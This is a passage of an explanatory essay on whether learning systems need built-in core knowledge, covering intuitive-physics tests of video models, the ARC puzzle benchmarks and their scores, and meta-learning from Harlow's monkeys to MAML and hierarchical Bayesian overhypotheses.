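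V-JEPA's knowledge of objects was incomplete. It did well on object permanence and on whether objects keep their shape, but hardly better than untrained copies on solidity and collisions. It had thus learned that objects travel on connected paths but not that the paths must be unobstructed, and Spelke's continuity principle includes both. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may need to handle objects itself.

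They also chose the number of opening frames that gave the best score for each property. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed setting and measured only 50.7% for V-JEPA on GRASP, though part of the difference may come from the version of the network. The IntPhys result seems more robust, since *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) reports 84.2% there with a fixed setting.

### The harder IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2*, by Bordes, Garrido and colleagues at Meta (2025), is a harder test in which the scenes look realistic, the camera often moves, and objects stay out of sight for longer. Each scene has four videos. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path and either turns aside or continues straight. Only the turn is possible when a brick obstacle is in the way, and only the straight path is possible when there is no obstacle. A network whose error is always higher for one of the two movements therefore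 gets half the answers right.

| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2, trained on far more video | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B, a video predictor | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answers in words | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not given | 96.4% |

The figures are inflated because Bordes and colleagues ran most of the systems about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. V-JEPA 2 had more training data than V-JEPA but did worse on the older test and only slightly better on the new one.

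The low scores don't necessarily mean that the networks lack the relevant concepts. V-JEPA handles only three or four seconds of video at a time, so it may lose track of an object that stays hidden for longer. The people in the comparison were also not infants, so their score doesn't show what people know at birth.

Instead of relying on prediction errors, researchers have since trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell possible from impossible videos using a network's internal codes. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies between about 55% and 68% for several kinds of video model. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2's score ranged from 41% to 78% depending on the type of probe. All the scores in that paper are multiples of 1/51, so they apparently rest on only 51 test cases. A more powerful probe may also learn some of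 the physics itself from its labelled training examples.

### What a network's surprise measures

Infants who look longer at a moving screen may only like movement, and a network's prediction error is ambiguous in a similar way. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested for this with a control similar to the one in the drawbridge experiment. They made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling, so each motion was normal in one setting and impossible in the other.

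In both settings, V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped. Its error depended on how the ball moved, not on whether that movement was possible. When the researchers counted any error above a single threshold as a violation, they flagged about 69% of the possible events, including every ball that landed normally on the platform. In a separate set of videos, replacing a clip with a repeated still frame often raised the error, even though nothing impossible happens in a still picture.

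This shows that the network's error is a poor general signal of impossibility. It doesn't invalidate the 98% score on the original IntPhys. That test also groups its videos in fours, so a fixed preference for one kind of movement would score near 50%.

Xu and Cai tested whether the error appears in the right place by marking where and when each violation becomes visible and comparing the error there with the average over the whole scene. For one partly trained network, the two measures gave different results for 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the network was right only on the whole-scene average, so its success came from something other than the violation. In the other 24, it was right only at the marked place, and averaging had hidden its success.

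### Video from children's head cameras

Several groups have trained networks on recordings from cameras that young children wore on their heads, because tutorial videos from the web differ from what infants see. The first large set, SAYCam, contains 472 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 32 months, who each wore a camera for about two hours a week.

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained general-purpose image networks, without labels, on about 200 hours of head-camera video from one child. The networks learned broad categories of things and could roughly locate objects in a picture. They performed worse than a network trained on all of ImageNet and were less sensitive to whole objects. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) added transcripts of what people said to the child.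 Their network learned to match many common nouns to the right pictures, including some unlike those in the recordings. The networks in both studies learned without built-in knowledge of objects or words, but neither study tested expectations about how objects behave.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues trained V-JEPA on SAYCam. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, against 52% for V-JEPA 2 in the same evaluation. Xu and Cai trained V-JEPA on BabyView, a larger set of similar recordings, and its score stayed near 50% on Piloto's tests.

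Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much better results from BabyView with a different design, BabyZWM. In training, the network receives one whole frame and a random 10% of another frame a fraction of a second away, and has to fill in the rest. The whole frame shows what things look like, so the few visible patches of the other frame mainly show how things have moved. The network therefore has to learn appearance and motion separately.

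After training the model, the researchers get answers from it by making small changes to its input. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they shift one patch of the cup and see which other parts of the predicted picture move with it.

On tests in which a hand moves one or two objects, BabyZWM scored close to 100% in most categories, but V-JEPA 2 trained on the same children's videos did not. A version of BabyZWM trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well as the original, even when it was trained on each recording only once, in roughly the order they were made.

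The tests are fairly easy. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting picture is, and the network is told where the hand ends up. The tests also cover only a fraction of a second, which is too short to test object permanence. Aw and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Do such priors help?

There is strong evidence that structure suited to objects and motion makes learning faster. PLATO, which has separate codes for objects, did better than similar networks without them. Aw and colleagues got substantially worse results when they spread the visible patches evenly over both frames, which removes the separation of appearance from motion.

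Built-in objects also help in games. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) argue that core knowledge is essential for learning the structure of the world. They cite AXIOM, a program that represents scenes as objects and masters arcade games within 10,000 steps of play, far fewer than ordinary deep learning methods need. AXIOM comes from VERSES AI, where Da Costa works. Good results in simple games also don't establish that core knowledge is essential elsewhere.

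### Is learning impossible without them?

Marcus has long argued for building knowledge in, and in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) he predicted that systems would "forever resemble GPT-2" unless they had detailed internal models of the world that drew on substantial knowledge. When GPT-2 had to continue a story in which two of six frogs left a log and three joined, it gave the total as seventeen. Later language models solve much longer arithmetic problems, so the prediction was wrong about this kind of failure. But they learned about number from text by people who already had the concept, so their success is little evidence about what a learner could do without that help.

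Networks that learn only from images can acquire some number sense. In 2019, Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder found units that respond to particular numbers of dots in a network trained only to recognise objects. Another group later found such units in networks with random weights. A rough sense of number may therefore arise from the way a visual system is connected, without innate knowledge of number or much learning.

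Networks have had more trouble with agents. Gala Stojnić, Moira Dillon, Lake and colleagues (2023) compared infants with neural networks on short animations in which simple shapes pursue goals. The infants expected an agent to keep its goal and act efficiently, while the networks mostly failed to show this pattern. The networks had trained on thousands of similar animations, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the failure.

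For objects, the results depend on the test and the network. The table gives how many hours of unique video each network was trained on. For comparison, a five-month-old has been awake for up to about 1,500 hours.

| Network and training video | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, web tutorials | 128 | Over 70% on each IntPhys property; 54% on IntPhys 2 |
| V-JEPA, SAYCam | 472 | 50% on IntPhys 2 |
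| V-JEPA, BabyView | Up to 868 | About 50% on Piloto's tests |
| V-JEPA 2, web videos and images | 1.73 million | 52 to 58% on IntPhys 2 |
| BabyZWM, BabyView | 868 | Near 100% on most short hand-and-object tests |
| BabyZWM, one child | 132 | Similar to the version above |

V-JEPA's results on the original IntPhys show that a general learner can acquire some expectations about hidden objects from video, but not that it learns as efficiently as an infant. Garrido and colleagues held the amount of computation fixed, so the network trained on 128 hours of video went over the same clips about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video. Aw and colleagues trained on a single pass through one child's recordings, which is a fairer comparison with an infant, but they didn't test object permanence.

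The failures on IntPhys 2 show that several current designs don't learn to handle complex scenes from the video available, and V-JEPA 2's scores suggest that more video of the same kind won't help much. These results don't rule out that another general learner could do it. Children also push, drop and grasp things, which gives them information that none of these networks receives. Su and colleagues think this may be what is missing.

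### Must the priors be innate?

A prior can be useful, or even necessary, without being innate. Aw and colleagues call their position a form of "architectural nativism". On their account, the network's design, learning method and procedures for reading out answers are innate, while its knowledge of the world is learned. This is close to Buckner's empiricism, which also allows innate machinery, but the readout procedures may go further than Buckner would accept. The procedure for finding a cup treats whatever moves together as one thing, which is very nearly Spelke's principle of cohesion. The researchers wrote this rule into the procedure, so the network didn't have to learn it.

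BabyZWM's abilities also appeared in a different order from the one the usual nativist picture suggests. If infants use an innate idea of objects to make sense of physical events, they should be able to find objects first. BabyZWM reached 80% of its eventual improvement on the physics tests after 8.7% of its training, but it reached the same point on finding objects only after 69.8%. Aw and colleagues warn that the order partly reflects how hard each test is.

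The chick experiments provide the clearest comparison between a network and an animal, because the researchers know everything the animal has seen. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood (2023) built a virtual copy of a chick's chamber and recorded what a chick moving through it would see. They trained transformers on these images, using closeness in time as the only signal. The networks then recognised the object from new angles, as the chicks had. General-purpose learning is therefore enough to explain this ability, the one that also depends on experience in real chicks.

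Learning from experience can't explain chicks' object permanence, which survived experience that contradicted it. A network like V-JEPA, trained only on videos in which hidden objects jump from place to place, would presumably learn to predict the jumps. At least one piece of core knowledge therefore appears to be innate in chicks, in the strong sense that nativists intend. Whether the same is true of human infants is still open, and a network's success at learning such knowledge from video can't settle it.

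## What have the ARC puzzles shown about priors and novel problems?

Core knowledge may matter well beyond infancy. Someone who already expects a scene to contain objects, agents and countable things has fewer rules to consider when facing an unfamiliar problem. In 2019 Chollet built a test on this idea, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It is a set of small grid puzzles, each with its own rule, that rely on core knowledge and as little else as possible. Chollet expected a successful solver to need core knowledge written in by its designers. Systems that learned nearly everything from data have since scored above 90% on the original puzzles.

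### Intelligence as efficiency

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and can probably learn many other things. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that this inference fails for machines. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was useless for anything except chess and similar games. He concluded that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. In outline,

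intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The full formula also weights each task by how much people value it.

Chollet defines priors, experience and generalization difficulty using Kolmogorov complexity, as shares of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share that the system's starting state supplies. Experience is the share that the training data supply, counting only information that is relevant and new to the system. Generalization difficulty is the share still missing given both the starting state and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly.

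Suppose that the shortest good program is 1,000 bits long. One system starts with 200 of those bits, gets 400 from its training data and has to work out the other 400 itself. Another starts with 900 bits that its designers wrote in, gets 50 from its data and has to work out the other 50. If both have perfect skill, the first scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67, and the second scores 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05. Nobody can score a real system this way, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Chollet offered the formula as a guide for designing tests.

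By this definition, a learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its data can succeed only where that rule also works on new cases. Chollet's example has two labelled points on a line, "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15. One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if the number is above zero", which wrongly labels the next point, −0.1, as "false". A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right, though it would be longer. This is compatible with the view of Goldblum and colleagues that a preference for simplicity suits most real data, because a bias can be useful on average and still pick the wrong rule in a particular case.

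### How data can buy skill

Designers can raise a system's score without improving its ability to generalize, by writing the solution into it, as they did with Deep Blue, or by supplying more data.

Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that answers each new case with the answer stored for the most similar old one. The similarity measure determines how far the table generalizes, and adding entries doesn't change that. But if someone can generate unlimited examples of a task, such as a video game, the table will eventually hold a close match for every situation and play well, with a score that reflects how densely its entries cover the game.

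OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When the public got access to it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters.

In 2019 Chollet thought that deep networks in general were much like the lookup table. He allowed that they might generalize more strongly, but said that a high score wouldn't prove it. A test that could show this would have to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen, provide only a few examples of each, and state which priors it assumes.

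### What an ARC puzzle assumes

An ARC task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same hidden rule turns each input into its output. The test-taker has to work out the rule and produce the exact output for a new input. The grids are up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. Chollet made 1,000 tasks by hand and kept 200 of them private.

The ARC tasks assume four groups of priors, which François Chollet took from Spelke's work. These priors concern objects, the pursuit of goals, small numbers (counting, comparing, adding and subtracting) and simple geometry, such as symmetry, rotation and containment.

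The tasks avoid language, pictures of real things and learned symbols such as arrows. Chollet also recognised priors about how to learn, such as the assumptions that the world has causes and that things change continuously. He didn't try to control for these, because he counted them as part of intelligence. In Buckner's terms, ARC is designed for test-takers who have some domain-specific priors, so that it can measure the domain-general ones.

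Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, describe one of the easier tasks. Each red cell gains yellow neighbours at its corners, and each blue cell gains orange neighbours on its four sides. On a small grid, with R for red, B for blue, Y for yellow, O for orange and dots for empty cells, the rule does this:

```
input            output

. . . . . . .    Y . Y . . O .
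. R . . . B .    . R . . O B O
. . . . . . .    Y . Y . . O .
```

To find the rule, a person notices that the old cells stay where they were and that the new ones cluster around them. The person then sees that the clusters differ by colour, describes each one relative to the cell in its middle, and draws the same clusters around the red and blue cells of the test grid. A description by position ("the top left cell turns yellow") would also fit this example, but it would fail if the red cell were elsewhere. People rule out such descriptions partly because they expect an object's surroundings to move with it.

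Even sensible rules can fit every example and fail the test. In another task, Favole and colleagues' solver found a program that drew lines from isolated cells towards other objects until something blocked them. The program reproduced all four example outputs. But the test grid had extra cells in the path of those lines, which none of the examples had, so it joined things it should have left apart.

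### Writing the priors in by hand

Chollet suggested solving ARC by writing core knowledge into a small programming language whose operations act on objects and grids. For each puzzle, a computer would search for short programs in this language that turn the example inputs into their outputs. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, did roughly this and solved about 20% of the private tasks. The approach dominated for three more years.

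Favole and colleagues' solver is a recent version of the idea, and is unusual in having no neural network. It divides a grid into objects, cavities, zones and repeated patterns, and can apply 55 kinds of action to them. An evolutionary search mutates and recombines programs, keeping those whose outputs come closest to the examples. With about an hour per task, it solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation tasks in the original ARC, but only 3 of 120 in the harder ARC-AGI-2 of 2025.

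The researchers had added operations until the solver could handle almost all of ConceptARC, a separate set of puzzles sorted by concept. This raised its score on the original evaluation tasks from 73 to 110, but its score on the harder ones stayed at 3. So having more core concepts helped only on puzzles that used one or two at a time.

Programs that fitted the examples also solved the test 95% of the time if they had a single rule, but only 47% of the time if they had four or more. The researchers point out that this may be because harder puzzles need longer programs, but a richer language also allows more programs that fit the examples by accident. A solver needs some sense of which combinations of concepts a puzzle's author would find natural, which a list of concepts doesn't supply.

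### How learning systems overtook hand-written ones

Test-time training changed the competition in 2024. A team starts with a pretrained network and, for each puzzle, temporarily specializes it in that puzzle's rule by training it further on the puzzle's examples before generating an answer. A team called the ARChitects reached 53.5% on the private tasks this way.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then made the breakthrough at the end of 2024, at a cost of about $4,500 a task, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). A year later GPT-5.2 Pro cost less than $12 a task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the competitions, responded to o3 in March 2025 by releasing ARC-AGI-2 and renaming the original ARC-AGI-1. The new puzzles have the same format but need more steps, and people spend about 300 seconds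 on each, compared with 30 seconds for an original puzzle.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program search, 2020 | about 20% | | |
| The ARChitects, test-time training, 2024 | 53.5% | | |
| NVARC, test-time training, 2025 | | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with extra software from Poetiq, 2025 | | 54% | $31 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, by February 2026 | 90.5% | 54.2% | $11.64 on ARC-AGI-1 |
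| Gemini 3 Deep Think, by February 2026 | over 96% | 84.6% | $7.17 and $13.62 |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. Competition entries such as NVARC's ran offline on limited hardware and were tested on fully private tasks. Commercial models didn't have these limits, and the foundation had to send them the tasks over the internet.

According to the foundation, pretraining alone never did much for ARC, and scores rose when systems began to adapt during the test, by retraining on the puzzle or by working through it in writing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that language models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026, though they had grown enormously since 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of adaptation as refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and improves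 it. It treats a chain of written reasoning as a kind of program in ordinary language. So Chollet was fairly close in expecting that a solver would search for programs, but these systems search in a language they learned.

Vahdati and colleagues conclude that every type of system loses half to two thirds of its score between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and that this reveals a fundamental limit on combining familiar steps. But in their own figures, Gemini 3 Deep Think drops only from over 96% to 84.6%, which is evidence against such a limit. People find the newer puzzles harder too. The average worker on an online platform solved 77% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, while the average participant in the foundation's own study solved 60% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The foundation's claim that people solve 100% means only that each task was solved by at least two testers.

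### Two very small networks

Frontier models were trained on so much text that their success shows little about which priors a solver needs. Two prize-winning networks from 2025 are more informative because they had no pretraining.

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million weights. It starts from random values and learns from grid puzzles, without any text. It keeps a draft answer and a separate set of numbers that serves as scratch paper. In each round it updates the scratch paper several times, using the puzzle and the current draft, and then revises the draft. It uses the same small network for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, so it beat the hand-written search of 2020 by a wide margin with no explicit list of concepts. Its main built-in advantage is that it reuses one network for many steps, the same general-purpose bias that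 helped a transformer chain two facts.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 weights and doesn't learn from other puzzles. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. Training minimises the length of a description of the network's settings plus the length of a description of whatever they leave unexplained, the same kind of sum as in Freeborn's criterion for finding structure. CompressARC then fills in the missing grid with whatever the most compact description implies. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

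Solving a fifth of the original puzzles is a striking result for a system that has no experience and uses little more than a preference for short descriptions and a suitable architecture. But some knowledge is built into the architecture. Its layers are equivariant, so if someone alters a puzzle in certain ways, such as by swapping two colours throughout, the network's answer changes to match. A person chose this design knowing what ARC puzzles are like. It is closer to LeCun's convolution than to Spelke's list of principles, since it encodes which differences don't matter and has no explicit concept of an object or a number.

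Both results count against the strong claim that a solver must start with human core knowledge. Such knowledge may still be useful, because both networks failed on more than 90% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, where the right rule is longer and there are more candidate rules.

### Gemini and the colour code

ARC's files record colours as numbers, and the foundation that runs the benchmark displays 3 as green and 6 as magenta. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and correctly matched magenta to 6. These pairings can't be worked out from the grids, and Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

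This doesn't show that Gemini had seen the test puzzles, which were not public. Knowing the colour code also doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the exposure was accidental or deliberate, or how much it helped.

The larger worry in *ARC-AGI-3* is that reasoning models make an old shortcut available at a higher level. A developer can ask a model to invent ARC-like puzzles, have it solve them, check each solution automatically, train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how millions of such puzzles could cover the space of likely tasks so densely that a model has little left to work out during the test. The model would then rely on a lookup table whose entries are ways of reasoning. In 2019 Chollet wanted ARC's tasks to be hard to generate artificially, but NVARC's winning entry of 2025 relied heavily on artificial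 ones.

Chollet and colleagues go further and claim that current models can reason only in fields that their training data cover well. They also base a forecast about automation on this claim. ARC provides only indirect evidence for the claim. The foundation believes that scores on its first two benchmarks are inflated because the training data contain many similar puzzles, but it hasn't compared a model trained on ARC-like puzzles with the same model trained without them. Outsiders can't make that comparison because the companies don't release the necessary versions of their models.

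### A test made of games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has up to five keys, an undo action and the ability to select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment to work out what the actions do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

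The designers again allowed only core knowledge, in the form of objects, simple geometry, intuitive physics and agents with goals. They excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted every game to be new. A pair of games failed their test if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. If the separate programs are equally long, the pair fails only if the shared program is no longer than one of them. Two games could therefore share most of their rules and still count as distinct, though the designers also reviewed each game in other ways.

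The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. It tests commercial models on 55 of the hidden games, which it calls "semi-private", and uses the other 55 only for its competition. It designed the hidden games to be harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practice on the public set would help less.

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level,

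score = (actions a typical successful person took / actions the AI took)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25%, and if it needs 100 it gets 1%. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than people. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so an agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

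Ten people tested each game in the final selection, and at least two of them finished it on their first attempt. At the benchmark's release, the best AI system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An agent that completed only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would score about 6.7%, so Opus must rarely have completed even a first level that efficiently.

Misreading the grid doesn't fully explain the failures. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness, which is software that manages what a model sees and remembers between moves. Researchers at Duke University had built that harness with knowledge of three public games. In another game, Opus scored 0% with or without it. The foundation excludes harnesses built for its games from the official ranking because the scores partly reflect the skill of the people who wrote the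 harnesses.

### What the public games can't show

Liew (2026) reports in *Explore Before You Solve*, a single-author preprint, that all 25 public games can be beaten by strategies that need no understanding. Ten can be beaten with one blind action, five with an action after a single probe, eight with one action repeated 50 to 200 times, one with repeated presses of a particular key, and one by trying a variety of actions. A software fault also let a player pass 18 of the games in a single step.

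Liew probably overstates the results by calling these games "solved". One blind action can hardly finish a game with several levels, and each "solved" game in the paper's main experiments received exactly the maximum score for one level. The strategies may have passed only opening levels, which the designers deliberately made easy and which random play can sometimes pass. One of the wins also coincides with an error message that Liew couldn't explain.

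The ARC Prize Foundation says that scores on its public games are not a valid measure of progress. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games and published the results on 3 September 2026. Less than six months earlier, the best score had been 0.50%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but its score depended heavily on the harness.

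| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. This resembles the set-up at the March launch, when each of a model's replies carried over to the next turn. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

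Both harnesses used the same weights and games, so the 37-point difference between the best scores is due to forgetting. A person who had to play from a few lines of notes, with no memory of writing them, would also do worse. The Provider Adapter figure is therefore a reasonable measure of what Astra can do, while the Standard figure is fairer for comparing it with models that had no such help with memory. Extra reasoning also made the Standard runs cost less, because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

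Neither score measures intelligence in Chollet's sense, because his formula divides by both priors and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a player gains inside the game. It is unknown how much relevant practice, if any, Astra's training included. The human testers had earlier experience too, probably including other video games, but nobody had generated thousands of similar games for them to practice on.

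Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 to $21 a game, depending on the session fee and whether they won.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules, and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves.

### Learned priors, dense coverage or symbolic models

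An empiricist can take Astra's result as evidence that a learner can get the priors it needs from data. Chollet argued in 2019 that designers should hard-code core knowledge, and the systems that followed this advice most closely are now far behind. A modest share of the puzzles doesn't require much prior experience either, as the Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC show. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how it trained Astra, and, as with language models' arithmetic, much of the training data came from people who already had the relevant concepts.

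A more sceptical view is that Astra had practised on so many similar games that few of the hidden ones were new to it. The foundation designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones, but a company could generate millions of its own, and the semi-private games had been passing through commercial systems since March, with a small risk of leaks. The difference between the two harnesses is some evidence against the extreme form of this view. A model that merely recognised each game could recognise it again on every turn, so forgetting its reasoning would do little harm. Astra did much worse when it forgot its reasoning, so it was probably working something out as it played. This evidence isn't decisive, because even a player who knows a type of game well has to remember what has happened in the current one.

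The symbolic notes partly fit Marcus's view. If Astra's rules guide its moves, then the explicit models of the world that he called for proved useful. But he also wanted designers to build knowledge in, and here a trained network produced the symbols itself. The notes don't prove that the rules guide its moves, since a model can write a tidy description of a game and choose its moves by some other process. Researchers could test this by changing one rule in the notes and checking whether the model's next moves change accordingly. This would be easy with the Standard harness, because the model keeps only its notes.

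These explanations are compatible. Practice on a great variety of games could teach a network to write down rules and test them, and that habit would then be a learned prior. But the explanations predict different results for a game from a family that no generator had covered. Astra's efficiency should fall sharply there if it depends on dense coverage, whereas if it has learned how to find out rules, it should still win but need more moves than usual. The foundation's hidden games were supposed to provide such cases, but nobody can check how much they differed from the training data as long as that data is secret.

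## Can the priors themselves be learned?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is when a learner takes a bias from earlier tasks to a new one, as Astra may have done with games. Psychologists observed it in animals long before anyone built it into a machine.

### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported on monkeys that had solved hundreds of small problems. In each problem, a monkey chose repeatedly between two objects that differed in features such as size, colour and shape, and the same object always hid the food. Each problem used a new pair of objects, so the monkey could only guess on the first trial. That guess revealed where the food was, so the second choice showed whether the monkey had learned from the first.

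Medin (1972) reports that the monkeys worked through 344 problems. Their second choice was right 52% of the time on the first eight problems, about the same as guessing, and more than 90% of the time on the last 112.

Remembering the old objects couldn't help with new ones, so the monkeys had apparently learned a rule for the whole kind of problem: stay with an object that had food under it, and otherwise switch. In the encyclopedia entry *Learning to Learn*, Thomas cautiously defines the phenomenon as the observation that earlier learning often helps later learning. Earlier learning can also do harm. If an experimenter moved the food to the other object after every trial, a monkey that followed the rule would be wrong on every trial after the first, while one that chose at random would be right half the time.

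### Learning within tasks and across tasks

Meta-learning has two loops. In the inner loop, a learner works on one task, such as a single pair of objects. The outer loop runs across many tasks and changes how the learner approaches the next task.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, turned this into a training method for neural networks, known as MAML. It looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in one or a few steps. Let θ stand for all the starting weights together, and let *L*ᵢ(θ) be the loss on task *i* of a network with those weights. The inner loop takes an ordinary training step on a few examples of the task:

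θᵢ = θ − η × ∇*L*ᵢ(θ)

Here η is the step size, ∇*L*ᵢ(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and θᵢ is the set of weights after the step. The outer loop looks for the θ that minimises

sum over tasks *i* of *L*ᵢ(θᵢ)

where the tasks come from some distribution of tasks, written *p*(*T*). The outer loop measures this loss on new examples of each task. It then moves θ a little in the direction that lowers the sum, using a step size of its own. Ordinary pretraining would minimise the sum of *L*ᵢ(θ), the loss before the step. MAML doesn't care how well the starting weights do, only how well the network does after a little learning.

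Finn and colleagues tested MAML on sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and inputs ran from −5 to 5. A network pretrained on all the waves together couldn't adapt to a new one from a few points, because its training data had given contradictory outputs for the same input. The network trained with MAML could adapt, and even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it filled in the other half.

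Finn and colleagues' conclusion that the network had learned that sine waves are periodic is too strong, because the range covers only about 1.6 periods and the network had been trained on points throughout it in earlier tasks. The half of the range with no points from the new wave was outside the data for that wave but well inside the data for the family of waves. The network also used ReLUs, so it would still predict a straight line far enough outside the range.

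MAML also helped with photographs. Networks had to tell apart five new kinds of object after seeing one picture of each, a task in which guessing would be right 20% of the time. Ordinary further training of a pretrained network reached 28.9% accuracy, and MAML reached 48.7%.

### What a stack of bags can teach

Suppose you empty several bags from a stack and find that some hold only black marbles and others only white. You then draw one black marble from a new bag. You would probably bet that the rest are black too, though a single marble is usually little evidence of what else a bag holds. You would be relying on what Goodman, who also invented "grue", called an overhypothesis, here the belief that each bag in the stack holds marbles of one colour.

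Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, show how a learner could acquire this belief from the marbles. Their model has several levels. The lowest describes the mix of colours in each bag. The next describes the whole stack with two numbers: β, the share of black marbles overall, and α, which measures how mixed the individual bags are. If α is small, nearly every bag is close to a single colour. If α is large, each bag has about the same mix as the whole stack.

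The learner treats a new bag as if it had already drawn α marbles from it, a share β of them black. After one real black marble, the chance that the next is black is therefore

(αβ + 1) / (α + 1)

With β = 0.5, this probability is 0.95 if the learner inferred from earlier bags that α = 0.1, and 0.55 if it inferred that α = 10. The table gives the results for longer runs of black marbles.

| Black marbles drawn in a row | Chance the next is black, α = 0.1 | Chance the next is black, α = 10 |
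|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99% | 75% |
| 100 | over 99% | 95% |

With the right experience of other bags, one marble does the work of a hundred.

Learning α takes few observations. Suppose the learner draws two marbles from each of ten bags, and the two always match. Each match favours α = 0.1 over α = 10 by a factor of 1.75, so ten matches favour it by about 270. The learner now knows a good deal about the stack after seeing only two marbles from each bag. Kemp and colleagues stress that people can acquire abstract knowledge before concrete knowledge in this way, contrary to the idea that they must build general concepts from well-known particulars.

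Some human overhypotheses seem to be learned. Children tend to assume that things with the same name have the same shape, even if their colours and materials differ. Linda Smith and colleagues found in 2002 that laboratory training could produce this shape bias in children younger than those who normally show it.

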